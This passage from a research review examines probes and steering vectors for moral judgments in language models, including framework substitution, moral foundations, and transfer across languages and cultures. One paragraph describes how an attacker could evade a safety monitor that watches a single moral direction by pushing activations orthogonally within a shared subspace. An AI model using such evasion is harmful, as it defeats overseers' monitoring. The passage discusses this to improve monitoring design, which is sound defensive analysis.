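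The directions for care and authority partly predict the direction for a conflict between them, and the two foundations contribute about equally. Reblitz-Richardson takes the equal contributions as a sign that the model represents the tension rather than a verdict it has already reached. The experiment can't really support this, because the labels mark whether a text contains a dilemma. A probe trained on them has no reason to pick up a verdict, even if the model has reached one.

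It is also unclear what makes up the other 88% of the dilemma directions. Reblitz-Richardson suggests features of moral conflict, such as the framing of a trade-off. But the dilemmas are short narratives and the foundation sentences are plain statements, so the difference in style could account for much of the remainder. Testing narratives that involve both care and authority without conflict between them would help separate the two explanations.

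### Separate directions for framing and verdict

In *Rule vs. Consequence*, the direction that tracks the verdict is almost completely independent of the one that tracks rule or consequence framing. Shi combined each framing with both permissive and prohibitive verdicts. An item's position along the verdict direction had a correlation below 0.04 with its framing, as did its position along the framing direction with its verdict.

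One direction represents how the question is framed and the other represents whether the conduct is acceptable, so this result doesn't show that models keep rule-based and consequence-based morality apart. Both framings also come with both verdicts, so a probe gains little by using one factor to predict the other. A model with a single good/bad direction would produce the same result if it also represented the question's wording. Testing for separate frameworks would require finding one verdict direction from rule-framed items and another from consequence-framed items, then measuring the angle between them.

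In the steering experiment, adding the framing direction shifted the models' judgments by more than one standard deviation, although that direction carries almost no information about the correct verdict. On pairs where the rule and the consequences call for opposite verdicts, adding it corrected errors on the rule-framed questions and left the consequence-framed verdicts unchanged. A general push towards "acceptable" should have affected both. However, there are few such pairs, so the difference could be due to chance.

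Shi describes the finding as sensitivity to a style of moral reasoning, not as evidence that the models have internalized ethical norms. That reading seems right, because the framing direction only modestly outperformed word-based baselines on new phrasings.

### How to run a substitution test

Researchers usually compare a steering direction with a random one of the same length. Even if only the real direction changes the answers, it may not do what its name implies. A "Kantian" direction, for example, could make a model more moralistic in general. To find out, researchers have to steer with a direction for a competing framework as well and score the answers for both frameworks.

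*Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable*, by Weilun Xu of the EPFL team and Zipeng Sun, does this for Kantian deontology and act utilitarianism. For each of 64 dilemmas, Xu and Sun recorded the activation at the last token of the prompt, once with a neutral request for a decision and once with an instruction to apply the framework. The average difference is that framework's vector. They then added each vector to the activations while the model answered new dilemmas. Another language model scored every answer from 0 to 1 for how well it applied each framework. For a target framework,

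specificity = target score with its own vector − target score with the competitor's vector

In one dilemma, a teacher suspects a student of cheating. OLMo-3-7B's ordinary answer scored 0.83 for both frameworks. An explicit instruction to reason as a Kantian raised the Kantian score to 1.00 and lowered the utilitarian score to 0. With either vector, both scores stayed at 0.83, so the specificity was zero.

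The same happened on average across 32 new dilemmas. Specificity was between 0.001 and 0.021 in the three models, whereas explicit instructions separated the scores by 0.81 to 0.99. The two vectors produced the same answer word for word between 5% and 33% of the time.

A small experiment can easily miss a real difference, so a difference near zero doesn't show that two directions are interchangeable. Xu and Sun therefore decided in advance that a specificity of 1/12 would be large enough to matter. In all three models, the upper end of the uncertainty range was below 1/12.

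The vectors in that test were fairly weak. Xu and Sun also tried vectors twice the size of the change that the instruction itself produces at that layer. To check that the method can separate anything, they built vectors for an optimistic and a pessimistic tone in the same way.

| Model | Cosine of the two framework vectors | Specificity, frameworks | Specificity, tones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.90 | 0.06 | 0.28 |
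| OLMo-3-7B | 0.85 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.28 |

The tone vectors, whose cosines are only 0.2 to 0.5, push answers in different directions, while the framework vectors mostly don't. OLMo is a partial exception. Both of its framework vectors lowered the utilitarian score, but the Kantian one lowered it more, at a strength that also made the answers worse in quality.

The geometry explains much of this. Any two vectors can be written as a shared part plus or minus a part that separates them:

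v_K = s + d and v_U = s − d

If the vectors have equal length and cosine c, d makes up (1 − c)/2 of each vector's squared length, which is 5% to 8% here. The rest mostly encodes a request to apply an ethical framework, without specifying which one. Steering with d alone, at several times its natural strength, produced between a quarter and two fifths of the effect of an explicit instruction before the answers deteriorated. A random direction of similar size produced at most an eighth.

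Xu and Sun also replaced the last prompt token's activation, at every layer, with the one it would have had under the Kantian or utilitarian instruction. This reproduced at most a tenth of the instruction's effect on the answers. The model apparently keeps drawing on the instruction's tokens as it writes, so a probe on the last token alone could miss much of what makes an answer Kantian.

The scoring is a weakness, because a second scoring model's Kantian scores correlated only weakly with the first's (0.22 to 0.34). The second model still classified every result the same way as the first, and the word-for-word matches don't depend on a scorer.

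### Six moral systems in one small subspace

*How Do LLMs Distinguish Normative Ethical Frameworks Internally?*, an ICML 2026 workshop paper, applies the substitution test more broadly, to six moral systems in 13 open models with 7 to 72 billion parameters. (Xu and Sun cite what is probably the same work under another title, as a study of 11 models by Xu, Rusnak and Kaplan.) Each moral system has its own direction, but the directions lie in a shared low-dimensional subspace, and steering with one system's direction can substitute for steering with another's, though how well depends on the target.

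The study calls the shared space an *endorsement subspace* because it seems to concern whether the model approves of something. According to Xu and Sun, the directions come from contrasts between frameworks. Subtracting one framework from another should cancel a general request to reason ethically, which makes such a request a less likely explanation for the substitution here than in Xu and Sun's own experiment. But the subtraction may not cancel approval. For example, if the utilitarian examples include more approved actions than the Kantian ones, the difference between them will partly be a direction for approval.

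In the study, steering changed how much a model endorsed an action about as readily as it changed which framework the model emphasized. So if adding a "utilitarian" direction changes the verdict, the model may have become more approving without becoming more utilitarian.

A safety team that monitors only one moral direction in a shared two-dimensional subspace could miss an attack. An attacker could push the activations at right angles to that direction within the subspace, which would change the model's judgments but not the monitor's reading. To detect this, the team would need to monitor the whole subspace.

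The study also found the subspace in base models. It traced later changes mainly to supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from example answers, and less to subsequent training on people's preferences between answers. The base-model result agrees with Reblitz-Richardson's finding that foundations share a component before either kind of training, although one study concerns approval and the other the presence of moral content.

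Other researchers report more success in steering a model toward one framework over another. In *Where Paths Split* (2026), Yuan, Zhang and Kasneci look for the points inside a model where it begins to process utilitarian and deontological reasoning differently. At each point they extract a pair of directions that distinguish the two, then make the smallest change that gives the activation the desired balance. They report that just blocking the non-target branch at these points increases reasoning in the target framework. This is consistent with the substitution results, because they choose directions that separate the frameworks, which discards much of what the frameworks share. But Xu and Sun point out that the evaluation is based on which framework an answer names, and a model can name a framework without reasoning in it.

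### Steering foundations, values and politics

*Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* covers seven models, each in a base and an instruction-tuned version. To build a vector for each of five foundations, excluding liberty, the researchers took the average activation for violations of the foundation and subtracted the average for breaches of convention. This contrast is stricter than comparing moral with neutral text.

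They first tried the vectors on Reddit posts that people had labelled by foundation. All 35 combinations of base model and foundation showed some separation, with standardized distances of 0.16 to 0.71 at the best layer. If the scores are roughly normal, these distances correspond to an AUROC of about 55% to 69%. The directions carry over from tidy vignettes to natural writing, but only weakly. The paper calls the foundations highly separable, which seems too strong for this result.

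The steering results looked stronger. In 68 of 70 cases, answers to a moral foundations questionnaire changed in proportion to the strength of the matching vector. But the researchers had chosen each layer partly because its response was positive and close to linear, so the count overstates how reliable steering is at a typical layer. They also scored only the matching foundation, so a care vector would have counted as a success even if it raised concern for loyalty and authority just as much.

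An appendix tests whether steering also changes answers to questions that aren't about moral foundations. The researchers subtracted the average activation for authority from the average for care, and applied the resulting direction while the model answered a questionnaire about personal values and a single question about political ideology. Steering towards care should raise universalism and benevolence, lower tradition and conformity, and make the model less conservative.

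| Outcome | Models with the predicted change |
|---|---|
| Universalism | 11 of 14 |
| Benevolence | 11 of 14 |
| Self-transcendence (combines the two above) | 10 of 14 |
| Tradition | 11 of 14 |
| Conformity | 10 of 14 |
| Conservation (a broader group that includes the two above) | 11 of 14 |
| Political ideology | 4 of 14 |

The researchers report that 76% of the predictions in the first six rows were correct. These rows are far from independent, since two of them combine others and the scoring measures each value relative to a person's average. Counting models is safer. Ten of the 14 models got most of the six outcomes right, and 14 coin tosses would give at least ten heads about 9% of the time. Some of the effects counted as correct are also tiny. In Qwen2.5-14B's base model, for example, the strongest steering raised benevolence by about 0.0002 on a six-point scale.

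The researchers suggest that instruction-tuned models have learned to avoid political positions. That may explain why the three Qwen2.5 instruction-tuned models' answers on ideology did not change, but it can't explain why the base versions of Llama became more conservative when steered towards care.

The paper includes models from Western and Chinese developers partly to interpret cultural patterns in this kind of transfer, but the appendix doesn't compare the two groups. Its table allows a rough comparison, in which the six Western models got 30 of 36 value outcomes right and the eight Chinese models got 34 of 48. Results vary much more within each group than between them. Mistral's instruction-tuned model got all six outcomes right and its base model got none, while all three Qwen2.5 base models got all six. The developer's country is probably not the main factor in success.

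### Why distant directions can be interchangeable

The effect of steering depends on which parts of a direction the model's later layers use. For a small push of size α along a direction u,

effect ≈ α (g · u)

where g records how strongly the answer responds to a push along each dimension. The cosine between two steering directions doesn't involve g at all, so it can't determine whether they have the same effect.

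Suppose the directions for two frameworks each combine a shared part with a part of their own, in the same proportions, and all these parts are at right angles to each other. If the cosine between the directions is 0.26, each direction has a component of 0.51 along the shared part (0.51² = 0.26) and 0.86 along its own part.

| What the answer depends on | Effect of direction 1 | Effect of direction 2 |
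|---|---|---|
| The shared part only | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| The shared part and direction 1's own part, equally | 1.37 | 0.51 |
| Direction 1's own part only | 0.86 | 0 |

In the first row, the directions are fully interchangeable even though they are 75° apart. Substitution can also be uneven. If answers about framework 1 follow the second row and answers about framework 2 follow the first, direction 1 fully replaces direction 2, but direction 2 has only 37% of direction 1's effect. The workshop study may have found this, although substitution would also look uneven if the model already gave extreme answers to one framework's questions.

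A small angle between two vectors doesn't guarantee that one can replace the other either. The Kantian and utilitarian vectors have cosines of up to 0.90, but they would still shift the answers in opposite directions if the answers depended only on the difference between the two vectors. Xu and Sun needed the steering experiment to rule this out.

### How this fits with the accuracy results

The same two directions can also give an intermediate transfer accuracy. In the earlier artificial example, with a cosine of 0.26, accuracy fell from 98% on the original task to 70% on another. Researchers studying the same model could therefore correctly report partial transfer based on accuracy, nearly unrelated directions based on the cosine, or perfect substitution based on swapping the directions, if the model's answers depend only on the part they share.

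This makes the EPFL transfer matrices easier to reconcile with the workshop study, which comes from some of the same researchers if the two titles refer to one work. Poor transfer between frameworks doesn't rule out a common component that drives the model's judgments. The mismatched ETHICS labels can also lower accuracy, regardless of how the model uses its moral directions.

A probe can also classify well by using information that has little influence on the model's answers, which may be why steering along the EPFL probes' directions did not improve ethical accuracy. Only an intervention can show that the model uses the information an accurate probe detects.

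The component that two moral directions share need not be moral, as the steering experiments by Liga and colleagues showed. A substitution test between frameworks should therefore include at least one non-moral direction, such as one that separates well-made objects from badly made ones. If that direction replaces the Kantian one as well as the utilitarian direction does, the frameworks are interchangeable only because all three directions share a component that represents general approval.

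## Transfer between languages

Translating a moral case replaces nearly all of its words but leaves the conduct the same. If a probe trained on English also classifies Chinese cases correctly, it can't be relying on English vocabulary or sentence templates. The tests between frameworks could rarely rule that out. But a multilingual model may give "betrayal" and its Chinese equivalent similar activations, so a probe that only detects words with unpleasant meanings would transfer too. The controls for sentiment and general goodness therefore matter as much between languages as within one.

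### Translated or native cases

Researchers can translate existing cases or collect cases written in each language. Translation keeps the content fixed, so a drop in accuracy has to come from the way the model processes the language or from a bad translation. But translated cases keep their original labels, so a Hindi version of ETHICS still records the judgments of Western crowdworkers. *Geometry of Values* (2026) uses English dilemmas machine-translated into Hindi, Arabic, Spanish and Chinese, and points out that this tests robustness to a change of language, not whether people in different cultures interpret the dilemmas alike.

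Native cases include local situations, norms and labels. They can show whether a probe works on what speakers of the language write about, but a failure is harder to interpret because the language, norms, topics and writing style all change together.

Translating both sets of cases separates the effect of language from the effect of content. For a probe trained on the English cases in their original wording, the design is as follows:

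| | In English | In Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Cases by English speakers | Source | Only the language changes |
| Cases by Chinese speakers | Only the content changes | Both change |

Suppose the probe scores 90% on held-out source cases, 86% on their Chinese translations and 65% on cases originally written in Chinese and translated into English. Most of the loss then comes from the content of the cases, so it would be wrong to conclude that the model represents morality differently in Chinese.

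*Does Cross-Cultural Alignment Change the Commonsense Morality of Language Models?* (2024) reports a similar comparison using fine-tuning instead of probes. Japanese models trained on a Japanese morality dataset translated into English were more accurate than models trained on ETHICS translated into Japanese. This suggests that culture may be a bigger obstacle than language. However, familiarity with the style of the Japanese dataset would also help on Japanese test items, so the advantage may not come entirely from norms.

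An easier option is to make two translations of each case, one literal and one adapted to local life. *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) sets out this design for harmful requests, with an English probe applied to the translated prompts. *Do Large Language Models Encode Institutional Experience?* (2026) uses direct and naturalistic versions of moral vignettes in nine languages. It also predicts where differences should appear. The verdict on whistleblowing or civil disobedience may depend on whether a country's institutions work, while the verdict on a private lie should not. However, GPT-4o generated most of the material, so even the naturalistic versions aren't native cases.

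### Does translation keep the moral content?

Skórski (2026), in *Moral Semantics Survive Machine Translation*, used Claude Sonnet to translate about 50,000 Reddit and Twitter posts into Polish. Annotators had already labelled the English originals by moral foundation. Skórski then trained separate linear classifiers on sentence embeddings of the English and Polish posts and compared their AUROCs.

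| Foundation | Reddit, English | Reddit, Polish | Twitter, English | Twitter, Polish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | 0.801 | 0.785 | 0.837 | 0.818 |
| Care | 0.850 | 0.843 | 0.845 | 0.835 |
| Fairness | 0.776 | 0.771 | 0.843 | 0.830 |
| Loyalty | 0.785 | 0.775 | 0.806 | 0.792 |
| Sanctity | 0.766 | 0.765 | 0.813 | 0.802 |

Translation had little effect on the classifiers' performance. The largest gap in any single collection was 0.047, for authority in tweets about All Lives Matter.

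Skórski trained a separate classifier in each language, so the result is useful for building test material but doesn't test transfer. An English classifier applied unchanged to the Polish posts could still have failed. The embeddings also came from LaBSE, a model designed to give translations similar embeddings, so the activations of an ordinary chat model might behave differently. The classifiers detect which moral foundation a post concerns, not whether the conduct in it is acceptable.

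Skórski attributes the larger gap for authority to cultural differences in how Poles talk about it. This explanation doesn't fit the data well, because every Polish post is a translation that keeps the label of the English original. A loss in the translation or the embeddings seems more likely.

Small changes of tone may matter more for right-versus-wrong probes than they did here. In one post, the writer asks whether it was wrong to sleep with someone to break up a couple, and the Polish version uses a coarser verb. The label for care or loyalty still applies, but the coarser wording could make the same act look worse.

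Cheng and Hale (2026), in *Beyond English*, reached a less favorable conclusion about Chinese. They found that applying English resources to machine-translated text often lost much cultural information, as did using Chinese word lists, while multilingual language models transferred reliably. The origin of the texts may help explain why their findings differ from Skórski's. Skórski started with English posts whose labels already fitted English categories, whereas Cheng and Hale wanted to measure moral content in Chinese discourse. Translating English cases may preserve the distinctions that English annotators drew, but those distinctions may not be adequate for Chinese moral writing.

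### The moral direction in five languages

The first attempts to transfer a moral direction to other languages used the method Schramowski and colleagues had developed for BERT. Hämmerl, Deiseroth and colleagues (2022), in *Speaking Multiple Languages Affects the Moral Bias of Language Models*, machine-translated the verbs and question templates into Arabic, Czech, German and Mandarin Chinese, and compared the moral scores with the human ratings from the original study. Their main model was the multilingual XLM-R, and they also tested a separate model for each language.

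| Correlation with human ratings | English | Arabic | Czech | German | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XLM-R, average over tokens | −0.30 | −0.07 | −0.03 | −0.14 | 0.10 |
| XLM-R after sentence training | 0.86 | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.86 |
| Separate models after sentence training | 0.86 | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.80 |

Averaging XLM-R's token embeddings gave scores almost unrelated to human judgment. The method worked only after further training on judging whether one sentence follows from another, a task that depends on sentence meaning. It then worked in all five languages.

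Hämmerl and colleagues apparently derived a new direction from each language's verbs, so this was not a strict transfer test. The directions could differ and still all correlate with the ratings. The ratings were also the same for every language, and none came specifically from Arabic or Czech speakers. The lower Czech correlation could therefore mean that Czech norms differ or that XLM-R handles Czech badly. The Czech-only model agreed better with the ratings, which suggests that XLM-R is the cause.

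The way a model learns several languages can also create agreement between them. An earlier short report by the same group, *Do Multilingual Language Models Capture Differing Moral Norms?* (2022), used a version of XLM-R trained to give translations similar embeddings. Its moral scores in different languages correlated more strongly with each other (0.92 to 0.98) than with human ratings (0.80 to 0.85). The group warned that this might reflect the training more than any shared norms. For the full study they trained their own version without explicitly matching translations, and the correlations between languages fell to between 0.78 and 0.95. Even then, German and Chinese agreed with English slightly more within XLM-R than the separate models did with each other, possibly because of English influence.

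To look for cultural differences, they scored parallel English-German and English-Czech film subtitles and read the 500 pairs in each set whose scores differed most. Most of the differences that stood out were misunderstandings. XLM-R scored the German "Pures Gift" ("pure poison") at 0.65, probably because "Gift" looks like the English word for a present. It also scored "I'll strangle you!" at 0.90 in German and −0.62 in English. Czech sentences containing the word for "crowbar" scored as very good.

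The last experiment used the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, which has survey data from several countries. No model's scores matched the average human pattern in any of the countries compared. But Hämmerl and colleagues had to reword many items first, because the models handled negation poorly and gave low scores to statements that condemn bad conduct. The human samples were mostly educated and left-leaning, and in the Western countries people differed more within a country than between countries. The researchers concluded that the models do differ between languages, but that comprehension errors were too common to attribute the differences to culture.

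### English and Chinese probes in Llama

Hu and colleagues ran a strict transfer test. They trained their ten virtue and vice probes on activations from Llama 3.1 8B, separately in English and Chinese, and applied each probe to the other language. A negative asymmetry score means the Chinese probe transferred better.

| Class | Asymmetry | Hu and colleagues' explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Care | −0.28 | The Confucian idea of *ren* (benevolence) is broader than avoiding harm |
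| Loyalty, vice | −0.29 | Betrayal in Chinese covers duties to family and community, in English mainly individual breaches |
| Sanctity, virtue | +0.30 | English training text draws on more varied religious and theoretical writing |
| Authority, virtue | +0.22 | English authority is general, Chinese authority is tied to filial piety and particular hierarchies |

Chinese probes also transferred better for the virtue of fairness. The asymmetry was below 0.06 in the other four classes. Transfer was good both ways for the vice of sanctity (degradation), but poor both ways for unfairness, the virtue of loyalty and the vice of authority (subversion). Hu and colleagues attribute the poor transfer to the two cultures sharing the labels but meaning different things by them.

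The asymmetries are large, but interpreting them requires the underlying accuracies, which the paper does not discuss. An asymmetry of −0.28 could come from accuracies of 50% and 78%, in which case the English care probe is useless in Chinese, or from 67% and 95%, in which case it works moderately well.

Each cultural explanation is plausible on its own, but together they are too flexible. When the Chinese probe transfers better, the result is explained by a richer Chinese concept, and when it transfers worse, by an overly specific one. If the care result had been reversed, the explanation given for authority would have fit it equally well. Unequal difficulty or a misplaced cutoff could also contribute to these differences, as with asymmetries between frameworks.

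A simpler explanation is that the English and Chinese cases differ in more than language. Hu and colleagues had Gemini 3 Pro write the two sets separately, rather than translating one into the other. It built the English sentences around keywords from an English moral dictionary and the Chinese sentences around keywords from a Chinese one, whose compilers set out to capture concepts specific to Chinese culture. This gave 4,208 English and 11,014 Chinese samples, without large-scale human checking.

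The two dictionaries classify conduct differently. The Chinese examples of loyalty include an official who refuses all bribes, which Hu and colleagues acknowledge would normally count as fairness in a Western scheme. A perfect English loyalty probe would reject this case and be marked wrong. Similar mismatches appear in the other two classes with poor transfer. The English example of unfairness is someone who argues for unequal pay, while the Chinese one is someone who praises colleagues but belittles them behind their backs. The English example of subversion is spreading heresies, and the Chinese one is leading a protest.

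These differences between the dictionaries are partly cultural, so Hu and colleagues have reason to bring up culture. But the differences would lower transfer even if Llama represented every case identically in both languages. We therefore can't tell from the results whether culture shaped the model's activations or only the choice of cases.

Sample size probably matters too, since 2.6 times as many examples should make the Chinese probes less noisy. It can't be the only cause, because the English probes transferred better in two classes.

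Translating each dataset into the other language would settle much of this. If an English care probe did well on English cases translated into Chinese but badly on Chinese cases translated into English, the asymmetry would come from the dictionaries. If it also failed on the translated English cases, the asymmetry would more likely come from how the model handles Chinese.

The good transfer for degradation is the best evidence here that the languages share something, because it held even when the dictionary changed. Hu and colleagues attribute it to a common core of disgust, which also makes it weaker as moral evidence. Words like "defiled" and "filthy" are unpleasant in both languages, so a probe for unpleasantness might transfer as well.

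They also take the high accuracy of their Chinese probes on Chinese text as a sign that moral concepts are aligned between the languages. In a ten-way classification, where guessing would score 10%, accuracy peaked at about 66% in English and 63% in Chinese. These similar scores show that the information is present in both languages, but they don't show that it is aligned, because two equally accurate probes can point in unrelated directions.

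### Languages with little training data

English and Chinese are both well represented in training data, so transfer between them is relatively easy. The newest probe tests in less common languages cover harmful requests, not moral judgments in general, but the same method can be applied directly to moral judgments.

In *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026) computed a harmfulness direction in each of three models from ten well-resourced languages. They used it to score prompts in 13 other languages, six of which, including Swahili, Burmese and Yoruba, have very little text on the web. The direction separated harmful from harmless prompts in nearly all 13 languages, mostly with an AUROC above 0.85, even where the models usually failed to refuse the harmful prompts.

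Balani and Panda (2026), in *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide*, argue that such results depend on which harmless prompts are used. They trained harmfulness probes on English and tested them on translations in nine languages. In the easy version of the test, the harmless prompts were ordinary instructions from an unrelated dataset. In the hard version, all the prompts came from XSTest, where safe requests resemble unsafe ones. They describe the 200 "harmful" prompts in the hard version as safe requests, which is probably a slip, since XSTest's contrast prompts are unsafe. Some of the AUROCs for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct are given below.

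| Language | Easy version | Hard version |
|---|---|---|
| French | 1.000 | 0.993 |
| Vietnamese | 1.000 | 0.981 |
| Hindi | 1.000 | 0.931 |
| Telugu | 0.998 | 0.791 |
| Swahili | 0.991 | 0.786 |
| Amharic | 0.977 | 0.561 |

Transfer between languages collapses on the hard version, a drop that is almost invisible on the easy version. Aya-Expanse-8B, a model from a different family, showed nearly the same pattern, with 0.547 for Amharic.

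To check translation quality, Balani and Panda translated the prompts back into English and measured how closely they matched the originals. Telugu and Vietnamese scored about the same (68.6 and 67.6 out of 100), but AUROC fell between the two versions by 0.208 for Telugu and only 0.019 for Vietnamese. This is decent evidence that bad translation doesn't fully explain the drop, though the same system translated in both directions and might have partly undone its own mistakes.

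The tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, may also explain some of the losses. Qwen's tokenizer needs about eight tokens in Telugu for each English word, which might weaken the information that reaches the last token. But Hindi needs about as many tokens as Amharic (just over five) and lost far less. With only nine languages, Balani and Panda could not separate the effect of tokenization from that of scarce training data.

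The choice of layer may also have contributed. They picked the layer where the probe did best in English (layer 23 of 28 for the hard version in Qwen), but other languages may carry the same information at a different depth. According to *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (2026), the direction for refusing requests in Bashkir is almost at right angles to the English one at layer 30, with a cosine of −0.01, but the Bashkir signal peaks around layers 35 to 40. The Tajik signal peaks around layers 20 to 25. Testing only the layer that works best in English can miss a related signal at another layer, which is another reason to plot the scores at every layer.

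The near-identical pairs in ETHICS are a harder test for a moral probe than unrelated neutral sentences. A claim that a right-versus-wrong probe transfers to Swahili or Amharic should rest on pairs like these, and a speaker of the language should check that the translation preserves the contrast in each pair.

### Different verdicts along a shared direction

A model can have the same moral direction across languages and still give different verdicts depending on the language. In *One Model, Many Morals*, Farid, Lin and colleagues (2025) document that verdicts differ between languages in 13 open models with 2 to 70 billion parameters. They asked each model to reason step by step about moral cases in Arabic, Chinese, English, Hindi, Russian and Spanish. Some cases were translated from English or Chinese benchmarks, and others came from UniMoral, a dataset with labels from speakers of each language.

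On the translated English benchmarks, the models did best in English. On the Chinese benchmark, they scored highest in Russian, with an F1 score of 0.51, slightly above their scores in English, Chinese and Spanish. On the native cases, they matched the local labels best in English.

| Language | F1 on native cases |
|---|---|
| English | 0.75 |
| Spanish | 0.63 |
| Chinese | 0.62 |
| Russian | 0.57 |
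| Arabic | 0.47 |
| Hindi | 0.32 |

Farid and colleagues conclude that neither translation nor the origin of the labels can be the main reason for the English advantage. The native labels support that conclusion, but the scores don't necessarily measure moral differences. If annotators disagree more in one language, its labels are noisier and harder for any model to match. The Hindi result looks especially odd. A model that always gives the same answer gets a weighted F1 of 0.33 when there are two equally common answers, so the models may have had trouble with the task itself in Hindi.

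The explanations varied less than the verdicts. Farid and colleagues had Llama-3.3-70B label the ethical frameworks in explanations by Qwen3.5-27B, the model with the best average score. Utilitarian reasoning was the most common in every language except Hindi, where deontological reasoning was. They also checked whether the models' choices on the native cases followed the moral values of the people who had labelled those cases. The associations were few and inconsistent, and none was statistically significant in Arabic, Chinese or Hindi. Farid and colleagues conclude that changing the language changes the judgments but does not make the moral abstractions behind them local.

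In *Multilingual large language models and cultural diversity*, Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026) found that one multilingual model's civic and moral evaluations varied with the language of the prompt. However, this variation did not preserve the moral diversity between countries seen in the World Values Survey and the European Values Study.

Farid and colleagues' evidence about frameworks comes from written explanations, which may not reflect the computation that produced the verdicts. An expert checked the labelling on only 40 explanations, in English and Hindi. The team also traced phrases in OLMo-2-32B's answers to its training data and found little verbatim copying, about 3% of the English text. Most of the matching web pages were in the language of the answer, which they take to mean that similar abstractions arise from different training texts. But a search for exact phrases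 will mostly find pages in the same language, so it can't show that the model learned its moral reasoning separately in each language.

None of this work used probes, but the probe results suggest how a shared direction could produce different verdicts. The simplest way is for scores to shift between languages. Aziz and colleagues found that harmful prompts scored lower along the shared direction in low-resource languages, where the refusal rate for harmful requests was 43.9%, compared with 87.9% in the well-resourced languages. If refusal depends on a fixed threshold and the scores are roughly normal with constant spread, a shift of 1.3 standard deviations would produce that difference. The direction could still separate harmful from harmless prompts as well as before if the scores of harmless prompts shifted equally. In the same way, a model might rank cheating below helping in both English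 and Hindi but condemn the cheating only in English.

A model could also use the same direction in both languages but place particular cases differently along it. It might judge an adult who ignores a parent's wishes more harshly when asked in Chinese than in English, but judge theft the same way in both. A model that followed local norms would behave like this. A transfer test with translated English labels would count the harsher judgment as an error, so only labels from native speakers could show that it was correct.

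The model's verdict may also change after the probe reads the activations. *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language* (2026) covers English and Chinese moral judgments by 13 models and reports that the language a model reasons in accounts for about twice as much of the variation as the language of the question. A probe on the last token of the prompt reads activations from before the model has written any reasoning, so it can't detect that effect.

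Plotting the probe's scores for the same translated cases in each language helps distinguish these possibilities. If all the scores shift together, the cutoff is probably the problem. If only the cases where local norms differ shift, the model may be placing those cases differently, and native speakers can judge whether it does so correctly. If the scores stay the same while the model's answers change, the difference probably arises later or outside the probe's direction. Steering would then be the natural next test, but *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* left open whether a moral direction from English text can steer a model's answers in another language.

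## Transfer between cultures and political viewpoints

Judging a scenario by another culture's norms can change its correct label, whereas translating it does not. For example, according to *The Culture Within* (Arif, Danisman and colleagues, 2026), a study of how language models use cultural information, a host in Indonesia usually puts a wrapped present aside and opens it later. In some other countries, that could look ungrateful. Researchers therefore have to choose whose labels the probe should match, and that choice partly determines whether the transfer counts as a success.

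### Western judgments and norms from 75 countries

Ramezani and Xu trained right-versus-wrong directions on commonsense items from ETHICS, which reflect Western judgments, then applied the directions to social norms from 75 countries. The 1,818 scenarios come from the NORMAD dataset and are all in English. In one, Emily uses both hands to give her friend Nadia a bouquet, which is acceptable in Lebanon. In another, Sam says a quick "Hi" to an acquaintance in a park and walks on, which the dataset labels unacceptable. Each prompt asks whether the conduct is acceptable, tells the model to answer yes or no, and does not name the country.

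They gave every scenario an alignment score, which is the cosine similarity between the activation at the last token of the prompt and the probe's direction. A high score means that the activation leans towards the "right" side. Ramezani and Xu then measured how strongly the model leaned towards the wrong answer:

negativity bias = log [p(no) / p(yes)], for norms that are acceptable locally

positivity bias = log [p(yes) / p(no)], for norms that are unacceptable locally

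In the instruction-tuned LLaMA-2 13B, the alignment score had a correlation of −0.545 with negativity bias across 943 acceptable norms, and 0.588 with positivity bias across 875 unacceptable ones. So the model tended to reject acceptable conduct that scored low on the ethics direction and to approve unacceptable conduct that scored high. Acceptable norms that the model recognized as acceptable scored an average of 1.087 standard deviations higher than those it rejected (Cohen's d). If the scores are roughly normally distributed, a recognized norm outscores a rejected one about 78% of the time.

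Ramezani and Xu conclude that the way models represent morality limits how well they adapt to other cultures. They found similar patterns in the other models except Gemma-2.

| Model | Negativity bias, tuned / base | Positivity bias, tuned / base | Probe accuracy on ETHICS, tuned / base |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1 8B | −0.635 / −0.397 | 0.709 / 0.330 | 82% / 81% |
| LLaMA-2 13B | −0.545 / −0.302 | 0.588 / 0.324 | 81% / 80% |
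| Mistral 7B | −0.696 / −0.498 | 0.595 / 0.219 | 78% / 77% |
| LLaMA-2 7B | −0.286 / −0.295 | −0.053 / 0.019 | 71% / 67% |
| Gemma-2 9B | −0.274 / 0.045 | 0.147 / −0.027 | 68% / 62% |
| Gemma-2 2B | 0.024 / −0.095 | −0.067 / −0.017 | 62% / 60% |

The last column suggests that the exception is due to weak probes. Always choosing the more common label would score 51% on these ETHICS items, and the Gemma-2 probes do little better, so their directions can't be expected to track much. The tuned 9B version, the only Gemma-2 model that shows the pattern, also has the best probe of the four.

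The correlations in four of the six pairs are clearly stronger after instruction tuning. Ramezani and Xu suggest that tuning strengthens a model's ethical principles and makes it judge cultural norms more rigidly. But tuned models are also better at following an instruction to answer yes or no, so their answers may be less noisy, which would raise the correlations too.

### The direction tracks the model's answers

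Transfer accuracy would be the share of the 1,818 norms that the probe labels as local people would. Ramezani and Xu do not report it, and it can't be inferred from their correlations. Suppose a model gets 70 of 100 norms right. A probe that always agreed with the model would have a transfer accuracy of 70%, and its scores could correlate almost perfectly with the model's errors, whereas a probe that always agreed with local people would have an accuracy of 100%, but among the acceptable norms its scores might not correlate with the model's answers.

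The two biases are also the same quantity with the sign reversed, since a correlation of −0.545 with the log odds of "no" is a correlation of 0.545 with the log odds of "yes". The two main findings for LLaMA-2 13B are therefore one finding, that the model is more likely to answer "yes" when the activation leans towards "right", whatever the local label. This holds for its correct answers as well as its errors.

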